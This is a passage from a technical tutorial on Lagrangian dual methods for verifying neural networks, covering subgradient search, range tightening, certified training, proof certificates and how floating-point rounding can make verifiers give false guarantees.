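They assume that the noise in each input is independent, has mean zero and has sub-Gaussian tails, which means that $\mathbb{E}[e^{t\omega}] \le e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$ for noise $\omega$ and every number $t$. If the first layer has fixed weights $W$ and biases $b$ and the noise surrounds a reference input $\hat x$, the input piece is at most

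$$\alpha^\top (W\hat x + b) + \exp\Bigl(\gamma^\top (W \hat x + b) + \kappa + \tfrac12 \sigma^2 \lVert W^\top \gamma \rVert_2^2\Bigr).$$

The paper omits $\gamma^\top W \hat x$ from the exponent. The next piece contains an exponential of all the first layer's values together, so it can no longer be split into a separate problem for each neuron. The method bounds this piece from above by solving another convex problem.

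### Results for random networks and noisy inputs

In their first experiment, Berrada and colleagues tested whether a network can recognise images unlike its training data by its low confidence in them. They measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a familiar image gets a higher confidence than an unfamiliar one. The guaranteed AUC assumes that an attacker raises the confidence on each unfamiliar image as far as the verified bound allows. The baseline in each case pushes ranges through the network without multipliers.

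| Network and size of perturbation | Baseline | Functional Lagrangian | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, digits and letters, 0.01 | 55.4% | 65.0% | 86.9% |
| Convolutional with dropout, digits and letters, 0.01 | 0% | 29.8% | 71.6% |
| Convolutional with dropout, photographs, 0.001 | 0% | 29.5% | 67.4% |

Dropout switches off neurons at random. All the results in the table use linear functions. For the photographs, the search added 49 seconds per image to the baseline's 372 seconds.

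The improvement over the baseline is large, but the guarantees for the convolutional networks are weak. For comparison, a detector that guessed at random would score 50%. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) takes another approach to properties of this kind, splitting the problem into cases.

The second experiment measured the share of 500 digit images on which a Bayesian network provably keeps the right label. On six networks, the functional Lagrangian raised this share by 3 to 14.4 percentage points. The largest gain, from 60.2% to 74.6%, was on a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons. The search took almost nine minutes per image, compared with about 16 seconds for the baseline.

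Only the third experiment tested a nonlinear function. The network had fixed weights, and the noise in each pixel was random but never exceeded 0.04. The baseline, which assumes the worst possible noise, guaranteed an AUC of 5.4%. Linear functions, which use only the mean of the noise, raised this to 5.6%. Adding the exponential term at the input, which uses more than the mean, raised it to 23.2%, with about 15% more search time.

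Berrada and colleagues set $\sigma = 0.1$ for this test, which is larger than necessary. By Hoeffding's lemma, any mean-zero noise that stays within ±0.04 satisfies the tail condition with $\sigma = 0.04$. That value would have been equally valid and would have made the bound on the input piece smaller for the same multipliers.

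## Minimising the bound and tightening the neuron ranges

Now that a program can evaluate the dual function for any multipliers, it needs to find multipliers that make the function small. Dvijotham and colleagues use a subgradient method, which resembles gradient descent but also works for convex functions with kinks. Naum Shor and others developed this method in the Soviet Union in the 1960s and 1970s (Boyd and Mutapcic, *Subgradient Methods*, 2008).

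### The algorithm

Solving the inner problem gives a set of neuron values as well as a bound. These values usually break the network's equations, because the inner problem doesn't enforce them. Let $x$ and $z$ be the values that solve the inner problem at the current multipliers. The mismatches in the two kinds of equation are

$$r_\mu^l = z^l - W^l x^l - b^l, \qquad r_\lambda^l = x^{l+1} - h^l(z^l).$$

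A positive entry in $r_\mu^l$ means that the inner problem's solution has a pre-activation above its weighted sum. Lowering that neuron's multiplier lowers the inner objective's value at that solution. Each step therefore subtracts $\alpha$ times the mismatches from the multipliers, where $\alpha$ is the step size.

Together the mismatches form a subgradient of $g$. To see this, keep $x$ and $z$ fixed and move to other multipliers $\mu'$ and $\lambda'$. The Lagrangian $J$ changes along a straight line whose slopes are the mismatches, and its value at the new multipliers can't exceed the maximum there:

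$$g(\mu', \lambda') \ge g(\mu, \lambda) + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} (r_\mu^l)^\top (\mu'^l - \mu^l) + \sum_{l=0}^{L-2} (r_\lambda^l)^\top (\lambda'^l - \lambda^l).$$

This inequality defines a subgradient. Where $g$ is smooth, the gradient is the only vector that satisfies it, but at a kink many vectors do.

The whole procedure is short:

```
compute the neuron ranges, layer by layer
choose starting multipliers μ, λ and a step size α
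best ← infinity
repeat until the budget runs out:
    solve the inner problem at μ, λ  →  bound g, neuron values x, z
    if g < best:  best ← g, and store μ, λ
    if best ≤ 0:  stop, the property holds
    μ^l ← μ^l − α (z^l − W^l x^l − b^l)    for l = 0, ..., L−1
    λ^l ← λ^l − α (x^(l+1) − h^l(z^l))     for l = 0, ..., L−2
    choose the next step size α
return best and the stored multipliers
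```

If every mismatch is zero, the neuron values are the ones the network computes on a real input. The bound then equals the violation at that input, so it is exact and the search can stop. This is rare in practice because the relaxation gap is usually positive.

One step takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass. Solving the inner problem corresponds to the backward pass, and computing $W^l x^l$ for the mismatches corresponds to the forward pass. A classifier with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 200 neurons and ten outputs has 198,800 weights, so a step takes about 400,000 multiplications. Unlike in an ordinary forward pass, the layers can be processed in parallel, because the solution to the inner problem already gives the values in every layer.

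### Steps in the two-neuron network

The earlier two-neuron network, with output $\max(x_1 + x_2, 0) + \max(x_1 - x_2, 0)$, has only two multipliers. As before, its upper bound on $y$ is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{2} \max(-2\mu_i,\; 0,\; 2 + 2\mu_i) + |\mu_1 + \mu_2| + |\mu_1 - \mu_2|.$$

At $\mu = (0, 0)$ the bound is 4. Both neuron pieces reach their maximum at $z = 2$. The input piece is zero for every input, so the program can pick any input, such as $x = (0, 0)$, which gives weighted sums of 0. The mismatch is then $(2, 2)$.

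A step of 0.25 moves the multipliers to $(-0.5, -0.5)$, where the bound is 3, the lowest possible with these neuron ranges. A step of 0.5 in the same direction overshoots to $(-1, -1)$, where the bound is 6. This bound is worse than the starting one but still valid, since $y$ never exceeds 6.

At $(-1, -1)$ the inner problem chooses $z = -2$ for both neurons and $x_1 = 1$. It is indifferent to $x_2$, so take $x_2 = 0$. The weighted sums are 1, the mismatch is $(-3, -3)$, and a step of 0.1 brings the multipliers back to $(-0.7, -0.7)$ with a bound of 4.2. If the step size stays at 0.1, the search continues like this:

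| $\mu_1 = \mu_2$ | Chosen pre-activations | Weighted sums | Mismatch | Upper bound on $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | 1 | −3 | 6 |
| −0.7 | −2 | 1 | −3 | 4.2 |
| −0.4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3.2 |
| −0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| −0.6 | −2 | 1 | −3 | 3.6 |
| −0.3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3.4 |

The next step returns to −0.4, and the last four rows then repeat forever. The search reaches the best multipliers, at −0.5, but doesn't stay there because the mismatch isn't zero. At that point $z = 2$ and $z = -2$ are equally good for each neuron piece, and neither equals the weighted sum of 1. The program loses nothing by moving on as long as it has stored the bound of 3.

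### Why the bound doesn't fall at every step

One reason the bound can rise is overshooting, which also happens in gradient descent and is usually fixed by taking a smaller step. But with a subgradient method, even a tiny step can fail to improve the bound, because at a kink, moving in the opposite direction to a subgradient doesn't always lead downhill.

The starting point $(0, 0)$ is such a kink. If the program picks the input $(1, 1)$ instead of $(0, 0)$, the weighted sums are 2 and 0 and the mismatch is $(0, 2)$, so the step changes only $\mu_2$. A step size of 0.1 leads to $(0, -0.2)$, where the bound is still 4, and no step size in this direction lowers it. The step still helps, because at $(0, -0.2)$ the solution to the inner problem is the input $(1, -1)$. The mismatch there is $(2, 0)$, and another step of the same size leads to $(-0.2, -0.2)$, where the bound is 3.6.

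A program that accepted only improving steps would have stayed at 4. For the same reason, it is a bad idea here to choose the step size by searching for the lowest value along the line. *Subgradient methods*, a set of Stanford University lecture slides, gives $|x_1| + 2|x_2|$ as an example of how this can make the method converge to the wrong point. At $(1, 0)$ one valid subgradient is $(1, 2)$, and every step against it increases the function, so the line search picks a step of zero and the method never reaches the minimum at $(0, 0)$.

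### What convergence theory promises

The distance to the best multipliers is a better measure of progress than the bound. Write $\theta$ for all the multipliers together, $\theta^\star$ for a best choice, $g^\star$ for the bound there, and $r$ for the vector of all mismatches. Boyd and Mutapcic derive the inequality

$$\lVert \theta_{t+1} - \theta^\star \rVert^2 \le \lVert \theta_t - \theta^\star \rVert^2 - 2\alpha_t \bigl(g(\theta_t) - g^\star\bigr) + \alpha_t^2 \lVert r_t \rVert^2.$$

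When the current bound isn't optimal, a small enough step makes the middle term outweigh the last one, so the multipliers move closer to $\theta^\star$ even if the bound doesn't improve. In the step from $(0, 0)$ to $(0, -0.2)$, the squared distance to $(-0.5, -0.5)$ falls from 0.5 to 0.34.

Adding up this inequality over $T$ steps gives a guarantee for the best bound found so far. If the search starts within distance $R$ of $\theta^\star$ and no mismatch vector is longer than $G$, then

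$$g_{\text{best}} - g^\star \le \frac{R^2 + G^2 \sum_t \alpha_t^2}{2 \sum_t \alpha_t}.$$

With a constant step size $\alpha$, the right-hand side approaches $G^2 \alpha / 2$, so the search gets close to the optimum but may never reach it. If the step sizes shrink to zero but their sum grows without limit, as with $1/\sqrt{t}$, the best bound converges to $g^\star$. If the number of steps $T$ is fixed in advance, the constant step size $R/(G\sqrt{T})$ minimises the right-hand side, reducing it to $RG/\sqrt{T}$.

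This is slow. Boyd and Mutapcic calculate that reducing the initial uncertainty by a factor of 1,000 takes a million steps. Zamani and Glineur (2023) explain in *Exact convergence rate of the last iterate in subgradient methods* that any method that moves only along combinations of past subgradients has essentially the same worst-case limit, so choosing the steps differently can't improve the guarantee much.

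Typical cases can converge far faster than the theory guarantees. In the two-neuron network, $R$ is 0.71 when the search starts at zero, and $G$ is 4.47, so the theory guarantees a bound within 0.1 of the best after about 1,000 steps. A single well-chosen step of 0.25 finds the best bound exactly. In a real network nobody knows $R$ beforehand, so the formula for the best constant step has little direct use.

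Verification doesn't need to reach $g^\star$, only a bound of zero or less. Boyd and Mutapcic give a step rule for finding a point where a convex function is negative, and it fits this task:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{g(\theta_t) + \epsilon}{\lVert r_t \rVert^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small margin (not the perturbation size). For the property $y \le 3.2$ with $\epsilon = 0.1$, the search starts at $(0, 0)$ with a bound of 0.8 on the violation. The first step is $0.9/8 = 0.1125$ and brings the bound to 0.35. The second is $0.45/2 = 0.225$ and brings it to −0.1, which proves the property. The convergence guarantee for this rule assumes that some multipliers give a bound of $-\epsilon$ or lower. If none do, the steps needn't shrink and the search can keep jumping about, although every bound it reports is still valid.

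### Step rules in practice

Bunel and colleagues reimplemented this dual as a baseline for their own method. They compared several step rules, including constant steps, and got the best results from Adam, an optimiser popular for training networks, with a linearly decreasing step size. Adam keeps running averages of each multiplier's mismatch and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so each multiplier's step has its own scale. The first Adam step moves every multiplier with a nonzero mismatch by about the nominal step size, whether the mismatch is 0.01 or 100. This helps because neuron values can vary greatly in size from one layer to the next.

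To verify whole properties directly, Bunel and colleagues lowered the step size from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-4}$. For branch and bound, which splits the problem into many cases, they started at $10^{-3}$ and ran 260 steps for each case. These are reasonable first values, but the right scale depends on the network. On a network trained without a robustness objective, the bounds for some properties were still loose after 1,040 steps.

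Some theory supports linear decay, though it covers plain subgradient steps and not Adam. Zamani and Glineur proved a guarantee for the last point of the search. With the standard constant step, this guarantee after $N$ steps is weaker than the one for the best point by a factor of $\tfrac54 + \tfrac14 \ln N$, about 3 for 1,000 steps. Steps that shrink linearly to zero remove this factor. *Revisiting the Last-Iterate Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Methods* (2023) proved a similar result for noisy subgradients.

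Here a program has the value of $g$ at every step and can keep the best one, so the guarantee for the last point matters less than elsewhere. However, Bunel and colleagues' pseudocode returns the bound at the final multipliers, which may be looser than the best one found.

Linear decay requires choosing the number of steps in advance, which is a drawback for an anytime method. Zamani and Glineur proved that no single sequence of step sizes gives the optimal guarantee for the last point at every stopping time. If a user plans 1,000 steps and interrupts the search after 200, the steps are still large and the multipliers may be far from converged. The stored bound is valid but probably looser than one from a schedule planned for 200 steps.

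### Where to start

Zero multipliers are the simplest starting point and give the interval bound. For ReLU networks, one backward pass often gives a much better start. Kolter and Wong's dual has a fast approximate solution of this kind, and in the notation used here it becomes

$$\lambda^{L-1} = -c, \qquad \mu^l_k = s^l_k \lambda^l_k, \qquad \lambda^{l-1} = (W^l)^\top \mu^l.$$

The program works backwards from the last layer to the first. The slope $s^l_k$ is 1 for a ReLU whose range is entirely positive, 0 for one whose range is entirely negative, and $\overline z^l_k / (\overline z^l_k - \underline z^l_k)$ for one whose range extends to both sides of zero. If the last layer has no activation function, its slopes are 1.

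In the two-neuron network, $\lambda = (-1, -1)$ and both slopes are $2/(2 + 2) = 0.5$. The starting multipliers are therefore $(-0.5, -0.5)$, which already give the best bound of 3. In larger networks the starting multipliers are usually not optimal, because the formula for each undecided ReLU's slope ignores the rest of the network.

Bunel and colleagues started their own search from these multipliers and found that interval arithmetic gave significantly worse bounds on most images. Their networks had ordinary or adversarial training, and the ranking can reverse for networks trained with interval bounds. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) reports that such networks can have much higher verified error under methods based on linear relaxation, including Kolter and Wong's, than under interval arithmetic. Comparing the two starting points takes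 two evaluations of $g$, and the search can begin from the better one.

In branch and bound, Bunel and colleagues started each case from the multipliers found for the larger problem it came from. The two problems differ only in the state of one ReLU, so good multipliers for one are usually good for the other. This is safe because any multipliers give a valid bound for any problem on the same network, as long as the program recomputes the bound with the new neuron ranges.

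### Tightening the neuron ranges

Better multipliers can't make up for loose neuron ranges. Dvijotham and colleagues point out that the same dual method can also tighten the ranges. It can lower a neuron's upper limit by treating the neuron as the output of a shorter network that ends there and computing a dual bound on its value. It can raise the lower limit by bounding the neuron's negative from above and changing the sign of the result. The new range is the overlap of the old range and the computed one.

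Each bound uses the ranges of all earlier layers, so a program works from the first layer to the last and passes each improved range on to the next layer. Every intermediate dual bound is a valid limit, so each search can stop whenever its share of the budget runs out.

Suppose a third neuron takes the output $y$ of the two-neuron network and computes $\max(y - 3, 0)$. Since $y$ is at most 2, the result is always 0. Interval arithmetic gives $y$ the range $[0, 4]$, so the third neuron's pre-activation has the range $[-3, 1]$, and the ReLU's state looks undecided. Running the dual on this neuron first gives a tighter upper limit:

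| Bound on $y$ | Range of the third pre-activation | Best dual bound on the final output |
|---|---|---|
| 4, from interval arithmetic | $[-3, 1]$ | 0.75 |
| 3.5, from a search stopped early | $[-3, 0.5]$ | 0.43 |
| 3, from the best multipliers | $[-3, 0]$ | 0 |

Suppose the property is that the final output never exceeds 0.5. With the interval ranges, no multipliers can prove it. Tightening the ranges makes a proof possible, even if the search stops early. With the best multipliers, the tightened range shows that the ReLU is always off, and the bound becomes exact.

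Repeating the whole pass would not help in this example. The ranges in a layer depend only on earlier layers, so a second pass helps only if some searches in the first pass stopped too soon.

Dvijotham and colleagues bound the activations $x^l$ and then compute the pre-activation ranges by interval arithmetic. Bunel and colleagues bound the pre-activations directly, which can give tighter ranges because the search can account for dependence among the neurons that feed into each weighted sum.

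Either way, there are two problems per neuron. For a classifier with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, that is 800 problems per image. If every input has its own limits, interval arithmetic gives exact pre-activation ranges in the first hidden layer, so 400 problems remain. At 300 steps each, they take 120,000 steps, while the searches for the nine wrong labels take 2,700 in total. All the problems in one layer can run in parallel, but the layers have to run one after another.

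Tightening the neuron ranges is worth the computation when the network is deep enough for interval ranges to have grown large and many ReLUs are undecided. The computation is also easier to justify when several properties share one input set, since they can all use the same ranges. In a network with one hidden layer, there may be nothing to tighten. A program can also skip tightening for ReLUs that are already decided, because the relaxation represents them exactly.

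A compromise is to tighten the ranges with a faster method and run the full search only on the last layer. Bunel and colleagues did this in all their experiments, using the better of the ranges from interval arithmetic and from Kolter and Wong's method for each layer.

### Predicting the multipliers with a second network

Certified training changes the network's weights to make the property easier to prove. The loss includes an upper bound on the violation for each training image, but searching for good multipliers for every image at every step would take too long.

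Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018), in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, proposed predicting them instead. Their method, predictor-verifier training, trains two networks together. The predictor classifies images. The verifier receives the predictor's activations on the unperturbed image, together with the correct label, and outputs a full set of multipliers. The two networks share the loss

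$$(1 - \kappa)\,(\text{classification loss}) + \kappa \log(1 + g),$$

where $\kappa$ sets the weight of the property and $g$ is the dual bound at the predicted multipliers. Gradient steps on the verifier's weights tighten the bound, while steps on the predictor's weights make the network both more accurate and easier to verify. The printed logarithm has no real value when $g$ is −1 or less, which happens when the bound proves the property comfortably. The intended formula was presumably $\log(1 + e^g)$, which is defined everywhere.

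A verifier can predict the multipliers because any real values give a valid bound, so an imprecise prediction only makes the bound looser. In the two-neuron network, predicting $(-0.45, -0.48)$ instead of $(-0.5, -0.5)$ loosens the bound from 3 to 3.1.

The paper tests two designs for the verifier. The direct design predicts each layer's multipliers separately from that layer's values. The backward-forward design first passes information from the last layer to the first, then predicts the multipliers from the first layer to the last. This design is modelled on dynamic programming, which suits the dual function because each term of the function involves the multipliers of at most two neighbouring layers. A third option, always predicting zero, amounts to training with interval arithmetic.

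The table shows the verified error rate, the share of test images that the network misclassifies or for which the bound fails to prove robustness. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Images and size of perturbation | Zero multipliers | Direct | Backward-forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 5.00% | 4.44% | 4.72% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | 72.21% | 70.79% | 71.36% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 45.92% | 42.93% | 41.52% |

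Predicted multipliers gave better results in every case, but the gains on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were small. On MNIST the difference was 56 images out of 10,000, and the paper doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs.

The larger gain on SVHN probably comes from a more accurate classifier rather than tighter bounds. The backward-forward design cut the ordinary test error from 24.80% to 16.59%, while the gap between the verified error and the error caused by an attack grew slightly, from 7.9 to 8.4 percentage points. More thorough verification of the same classifier after training lowered its verified error from 41.52% to 37.56%, so much of the looseness came from the predicted multipliers, which are only a fast approximation to the best ones.

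The method took 6 minutes on MNIST to match the result that Kolter and Wong's earlier certified training had reached in 5 hours on a slightly slower graphics processor. Interval arithmetic runs at every training step, so the paper also halves the computation by storing each range as a centre and a radius. A linear layer then needs two matrix products, $Wc + b$ for the centre and $|W|r$ for the radius, instead of four.

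### Later results on certified training

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) showed that carefully tuned interval training reached the best verified accuracy of its time, which was evidence that training doesn't need tighter bounds. Networks can adapt during training until the interval bounds are much tighter on them than on ordinary networks. In 2019 *A Dual Approach to Verify and Train Deep Networks*, by many of the same researchers, called the advantage over interval training "surprisingly small" and left open whether training needs tighter bounds.

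The tuning mattered because interval bounds are very loose at the start of training. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* found that training on them alone often diverged. The usual remedy is to start with tiny perturbations and enlarge them gradually. The paper's method, CROWN-IBP, also mixes in bounds from a linear relaxation. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) notes that the weight on these tighter bounds falls from 1 to 0 during training, so training ends on interval bounds alone.

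Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) confirmed in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* that interval methods consistently beat training with more precise bounds. To explain this, they derived the conditions on the weight matrices under which interval bounds are exact, and showed that these conditions strongly restrict the network. For example, if two neurons compute $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2$, both are largest at the input $(1, 1)$, so the interval bound on the sum of their activations is exact. If they compute $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, they are largest at different inputs, so the bound is loose. Training that favours the first pattern makes a network easy to verify but limits what it can compute, which helps explain why such networks lose accuracy.

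The limit isn't absolute. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* cites a 2020 proof by Baader and colleagues that networks certifiable with interval arithmetic can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Such networks are hard to find by training.

According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), interval bounds were still the usual choice for certified training in early 2026, mainly because they are easier to optimise. The best recent schemes combine them with adversarial training and then verify the finished network by branch and bound, where tighter bounds are preferable. The paper also cites work suggesting that networks trained with tighter relaxations can represent more functions, and other work on making such training easier.

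## Checking that a reported bound is a proof

Finding good multipliers can take thousands of steps, but checking the result takes only one evaluation of the dual function. Anyone who receives the multipliers can do this without rerunning the search or knowing how it worked.

### What a certificate contains

A certificate consists of the multipliers and whatever is needed to establish the neuron ranges. The checker also needs the network, the input set and the property. The person relying on the proof should supply these three, because copies included in the certificate might describe a different network or a smaller perturbation.

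| Item | Source | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, biases, activation functions | The deployed network's own file | Reads them |
| Input set and property | The person relying on the proof | Reads them |
| Neuron ranges | Interval arithmetic, or extra multipliers in the certificate | Proves each range, starting with the first layer |
| Multipliers $\mu$ and $\lambda$ | Anyone | Evaluates $g(\mu, \lambda)$ |

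If the resulting $g$ is zero or less, the property holds. For the classifier with 198,800 weights, this evaluation takes about 200,000 multiplications, while a search of 300 steps takes about 120 million.

The checker can compute interval ranges itself, but it needs multipliers to verify ranges tightened by the dual method. In the earlier example with a third neuron, the range $[-3, 0.5]$ depends on the bound $y \le 3.5$, so the certificate must include the multipliers $(-0.25, -0.25)$ that prove it. These extra multipliers can outnumber those for the final bound. Tightening both limits of all 200 neurons in a second hidden layer takes 400 bounds with about 400 multipliers each, or about 160,000 multipliers, while the final bound uses 810.

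Branch and bound divides the problem into cases, and a proof needs a certificate for each one. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) describes α,β-CROWN's evidence as a dual certificate at each node of the search. The checker must also confirm that the cases cover the whole input set, since a missing case could contain a violation.

### Why the multipliers can come from anyone

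Suppose someone sends the multipliers $(-0.49, -0.52)$ for the two-neuron network and says they prove $y \le 2.5$. The checker computes the bound without using the sender's claim. The neuron pieces are 1.02 and 1.04 and the input piece is 1.04, so the upper bound is 3.10, which proves $y \le 3.2$ but not $y \le 2.5$.

Only the final evaluation has to be rigorous, so the search can use fast, low-precision arithmetic, a neural network's predictions or even a program with bugs. The checker should still reject infinite values and NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid operation), because some implementations of the maximum silently discard NaN.

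Certificates for linear programs usually tolerate less numerical error. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) certifies that $c^\top v \le \tau$ whenever $Av \le b$ using a vector $y$ of nonnegative multipliers with $y^\top A = c^\top$ and $y^\top b \le \tau$. The checker tests the equality exactly, so it rejects a certificate that is off in the twelfth decimal place.

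### Safe bounds for linear programs

Arnold Neumaier and Oleg Shcherbina published a way round this problem in 2004. It requires a finite limit on every variable. For the maximum of $c^\top x$ subject to $Ax = b$ and $0 \le x \le \overline x$, any vector $y$ gives the bound

$$c^\top x \le b^\top y + \sum_j \max\bigl(c_j - (A^\top y)_j,\, 0\bigr)\, \overline x_j.$$

The maximum of $x_1$ subject to $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, with both variables between 0 and 10, is 1, and the best multiplier is $y = 1$. If a solver returns $y = 0.999$, the usual dual value $b^\top y$ is 0.999, which is too low to be an upper bound. The safe formula adds $0.001 \times 10$, which gives the valid bound 1.009.

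This is Lagrangian relaxation again, with the equations relaxed and the variable limits kept. The dual function of Dvijotham and colleagues has the same protection, because the neuron ranges supply the limits. *Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming* instead repairs the approximate multipliers until they satisfy the constraints exactly, a step the network dual doesn't need.

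The safe formula takes little computation, on the order of $n^2$ operations when every variable has finite limits (Keil, *Verified Linear Programming*), but it is easy to get wrong. Guilbeau, Hossain and colleagues, in *A Review of Computation of Mathematically Rigorous Bounds on Optima*, found sign errors in the 2004 paper that dozens of papers citing it had not reported. On a small portfolio problem with a maximum of 18,000, the printed formula gives an "upper bound" of about 3,023, while the corrected one gives 18,963. They noticed the errors only when their own optimisation software produced contradictory results.

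A simple test catches many mistakes of this kind in a network checker. It runs the network on a few thousand inputs from the set and checks that every neuron stays within its range and that no violation exceeds $g$. A failure proves that the checker has a bug, most likely an invalid neuron range or an inner problem whose computed maximum is too low. The misprinted sigmoid formula fails at $x = -2$, where the violation is 0.081 and the supposed upper bound is −0.018. Passing doesn't prove the checker correct, and the test is unlikely to reveal rounding errors.

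### Rounding in the checker

Computers usually store real numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits, about 16 decimal ones, and the 32-bit format keeps 24, about 7 decimal ones. If a program using 64-bit numbers adds 1 to $10^{17}$ and then subtracts $10^{17}$, the result is 0.

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built an attack that exploits this effect. Their network contains a neuron whose largest value is $\omega - \omega + 1$ for a huge weight $\omega$. The network adds the 1 last and gets 1, but a solver that adds the terms in another order gets 0 and treats the neuron as always off. MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses mixed-integer programming, missed the violation in every test with three solvers and 8,500 combinations of parameters.

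They then used the neuron as a switch for a backdoor in a digit classifier. Whenever the top left pixel exceeds 0.05, the classifier's answer shifts by one digit. With perturbations of up to 0.1 allowed, an attacker can always trigger the switch, so the true error rate under attack is 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the network without the backdoor.

Changing every weight by a random relative amount of up to $10^{-9}$ exposed the backdoor on 98.3% of test images in a case where the switch still worked. About half of such changes instead leave the switch permanently off. Zombori and colleagues offer this as a defence only against their own attack, and expect other numerical attacks to be possible.

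The same error can invalidate a dual bound, because interval arithmetic gives the neuron an upper limit of 0 if it adds the terms in the wrong order. **Outward rounding** prevents this by rounding every upper limit up and every lower limit down. For $\omega = 10^{17}$, the next 64-bit floating-point number above $\omega$ is $\omega + 16$, so the computed limit becomes 16, which is loose but correct. In the dual function, each coefficient $a^l_k$ then becomes a short interval, and the checker uses whichever end gives the larger result.

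Smooth activation functions need one more precaution. The point that maximizes $\varphi$ for a sigmoid neuron is usually irrational, so a program can evaluate $\varphi$ only near it, where the value is slightly too low to be an upper bound. Where $\varphi$ is concave, a tangent gives a safe bound because $\varphi$ never rises above it. For $\mu = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$ on $[-4, 4]$, $\varphi$ is concave below zero, and its tangent at −2.06 is at most −0.3185 there. The true maximum is −0.3190. Above zero $\varphi$ is convex, so checking the endpoints is enough.

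**Exact rational arithmetic** avoids rounding errors. It works for ReLU networks with linear limits on the input because every floating-point number is a fraction and the dual function involves only addition, multiplication and comparison. Gokavarapu proposes having an untrusted solver work in floating point and export fractions for an exact checker. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that checking such a certificate for a linear program takes time proportional to the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions. A checker for the network dual can keep the fractions short by first rounding each multiplier to, say, the nearest 1/1024, since the rounded multipliers are just as valid.

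Exact arithmetic can be slow. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) uses upper bounds on how much each layer of a network can stretch its input. Computing these bounds exactly for a CIFAR-10 network had taken tens of hours. A 64-bit version that tracked its own rounding error took 19.5 seconds, and its results agreed with the exact ones to within a few parts in $10^{11}$.

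Formally verified checkers address bugs in the checking program. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that verifiers are too complex to prove correct, but a checker can be simple enough. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, came with a checker that itself used floating point. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a replacement, Imarabou, which avoids floating point and has a formally verified core.

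*TorchLean* (2026) is closer to the method described here. It includes interval arithmetic with a soundness proof in the proof assistant Lean, and a backward pass for dual bounds. A Lean reimplementation of α,β-CROWN's full search was still in progress.

### Rounding in the deployed network

Even a flawless checker proves a statement about a network that computes with real numbers. The deployed network rounds, so its results can depend on the hardware and the order of additions.

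Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for images on which rounding errors make a verified result wrong. They dimmed each test image until MIPVerify could only just verify it, found the permitted perturbation that came closest to changing the label, and then adjusted the perturbed image's pixels by tiny random amounts. They tried 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images on five implementations of the same networks, all available through the PyTorch software library. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that changed the label although MIPVerify had ruled this out. Of these cases, 32 used Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors.

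Loose bounds give incomplete verifiers some accidental protection. CROWN, which computes linear bounds, verified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones. When Jia and Rinard could also choose the network, they fooled CROWN too. They set a neuron's bias so that the neuron barely stays off in exact arithmetic, and made the label depend on whether the neuron's output exceeded $10^{-7}$. Rounding errors changed the label on all five implementations.

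Murray showed that exact arithmetic in the checker doesn't solve this, by attacking a formally verified certifier that uses rational arithmetic. The certifier uses a limit on how fast the scores can change to bound how much a perturbation could reduce the top score's lead, and it certifies an image if the lead is larger than that bound. On ordinary networks, Murray found false certificates only for perturbations of about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ or less, which are far too small to matter.

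Murray then added a bias of $10^6$ to every neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. This barely affects the network in real arithmetic, but 32-bit numbers near $10^6$ are 0.0625 apart, so rounding errors exceed the small differences that decide the label. Test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at the standard perturbation size, and an attack refuted 24 of these certificates. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9% of the certificates issued there). An untrusted network can therefore cause false certificates, although untrusted multipliers cannot.

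The dual bound can allow for the network's rounding with one extra term. Suppose the deployed network computes $z^l = W^l x^l + b^l + e^l$, where the rounding error $e^l_k$ is never larger than $E^l_k$ in absolute value. The penalties on a deployed run are then no longer zero, but they can lower $J$ by at most $|\mu^l_k| E^l_k$ per neuron. Therefore

$$c^\top x^L + d \;\le\; g(\mu, \lambda) + \sum_{l,k} |\mu^l_k|\, E^l_k,$$

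provided that the neuron ranges also contain the rounded values. A ReLU adds no rounding error, while other activation functions need a similar term with $|\lambda^l_k|$. For a sum of $n$ products and a bias, $E$ is roughly $(n+1)u$ times the sum of the terms' absolute values, whatever the order of addition, as long as no number is too large or too small for the format. Here $u$ is $2^{-24}$ for 32-bit numbers and $2^{-53}$ for 64-bit ones. With 784 inputs, the factor $(n+1)u$ is about $5 \times 10^{-5}$ in the first case and $9 \times 10^{-14}$ in the second. With Murray's altered networks, the extra term becomes large and the proof fails, as it should. Winograd convolution computes its sums differently and needs its own error bound.

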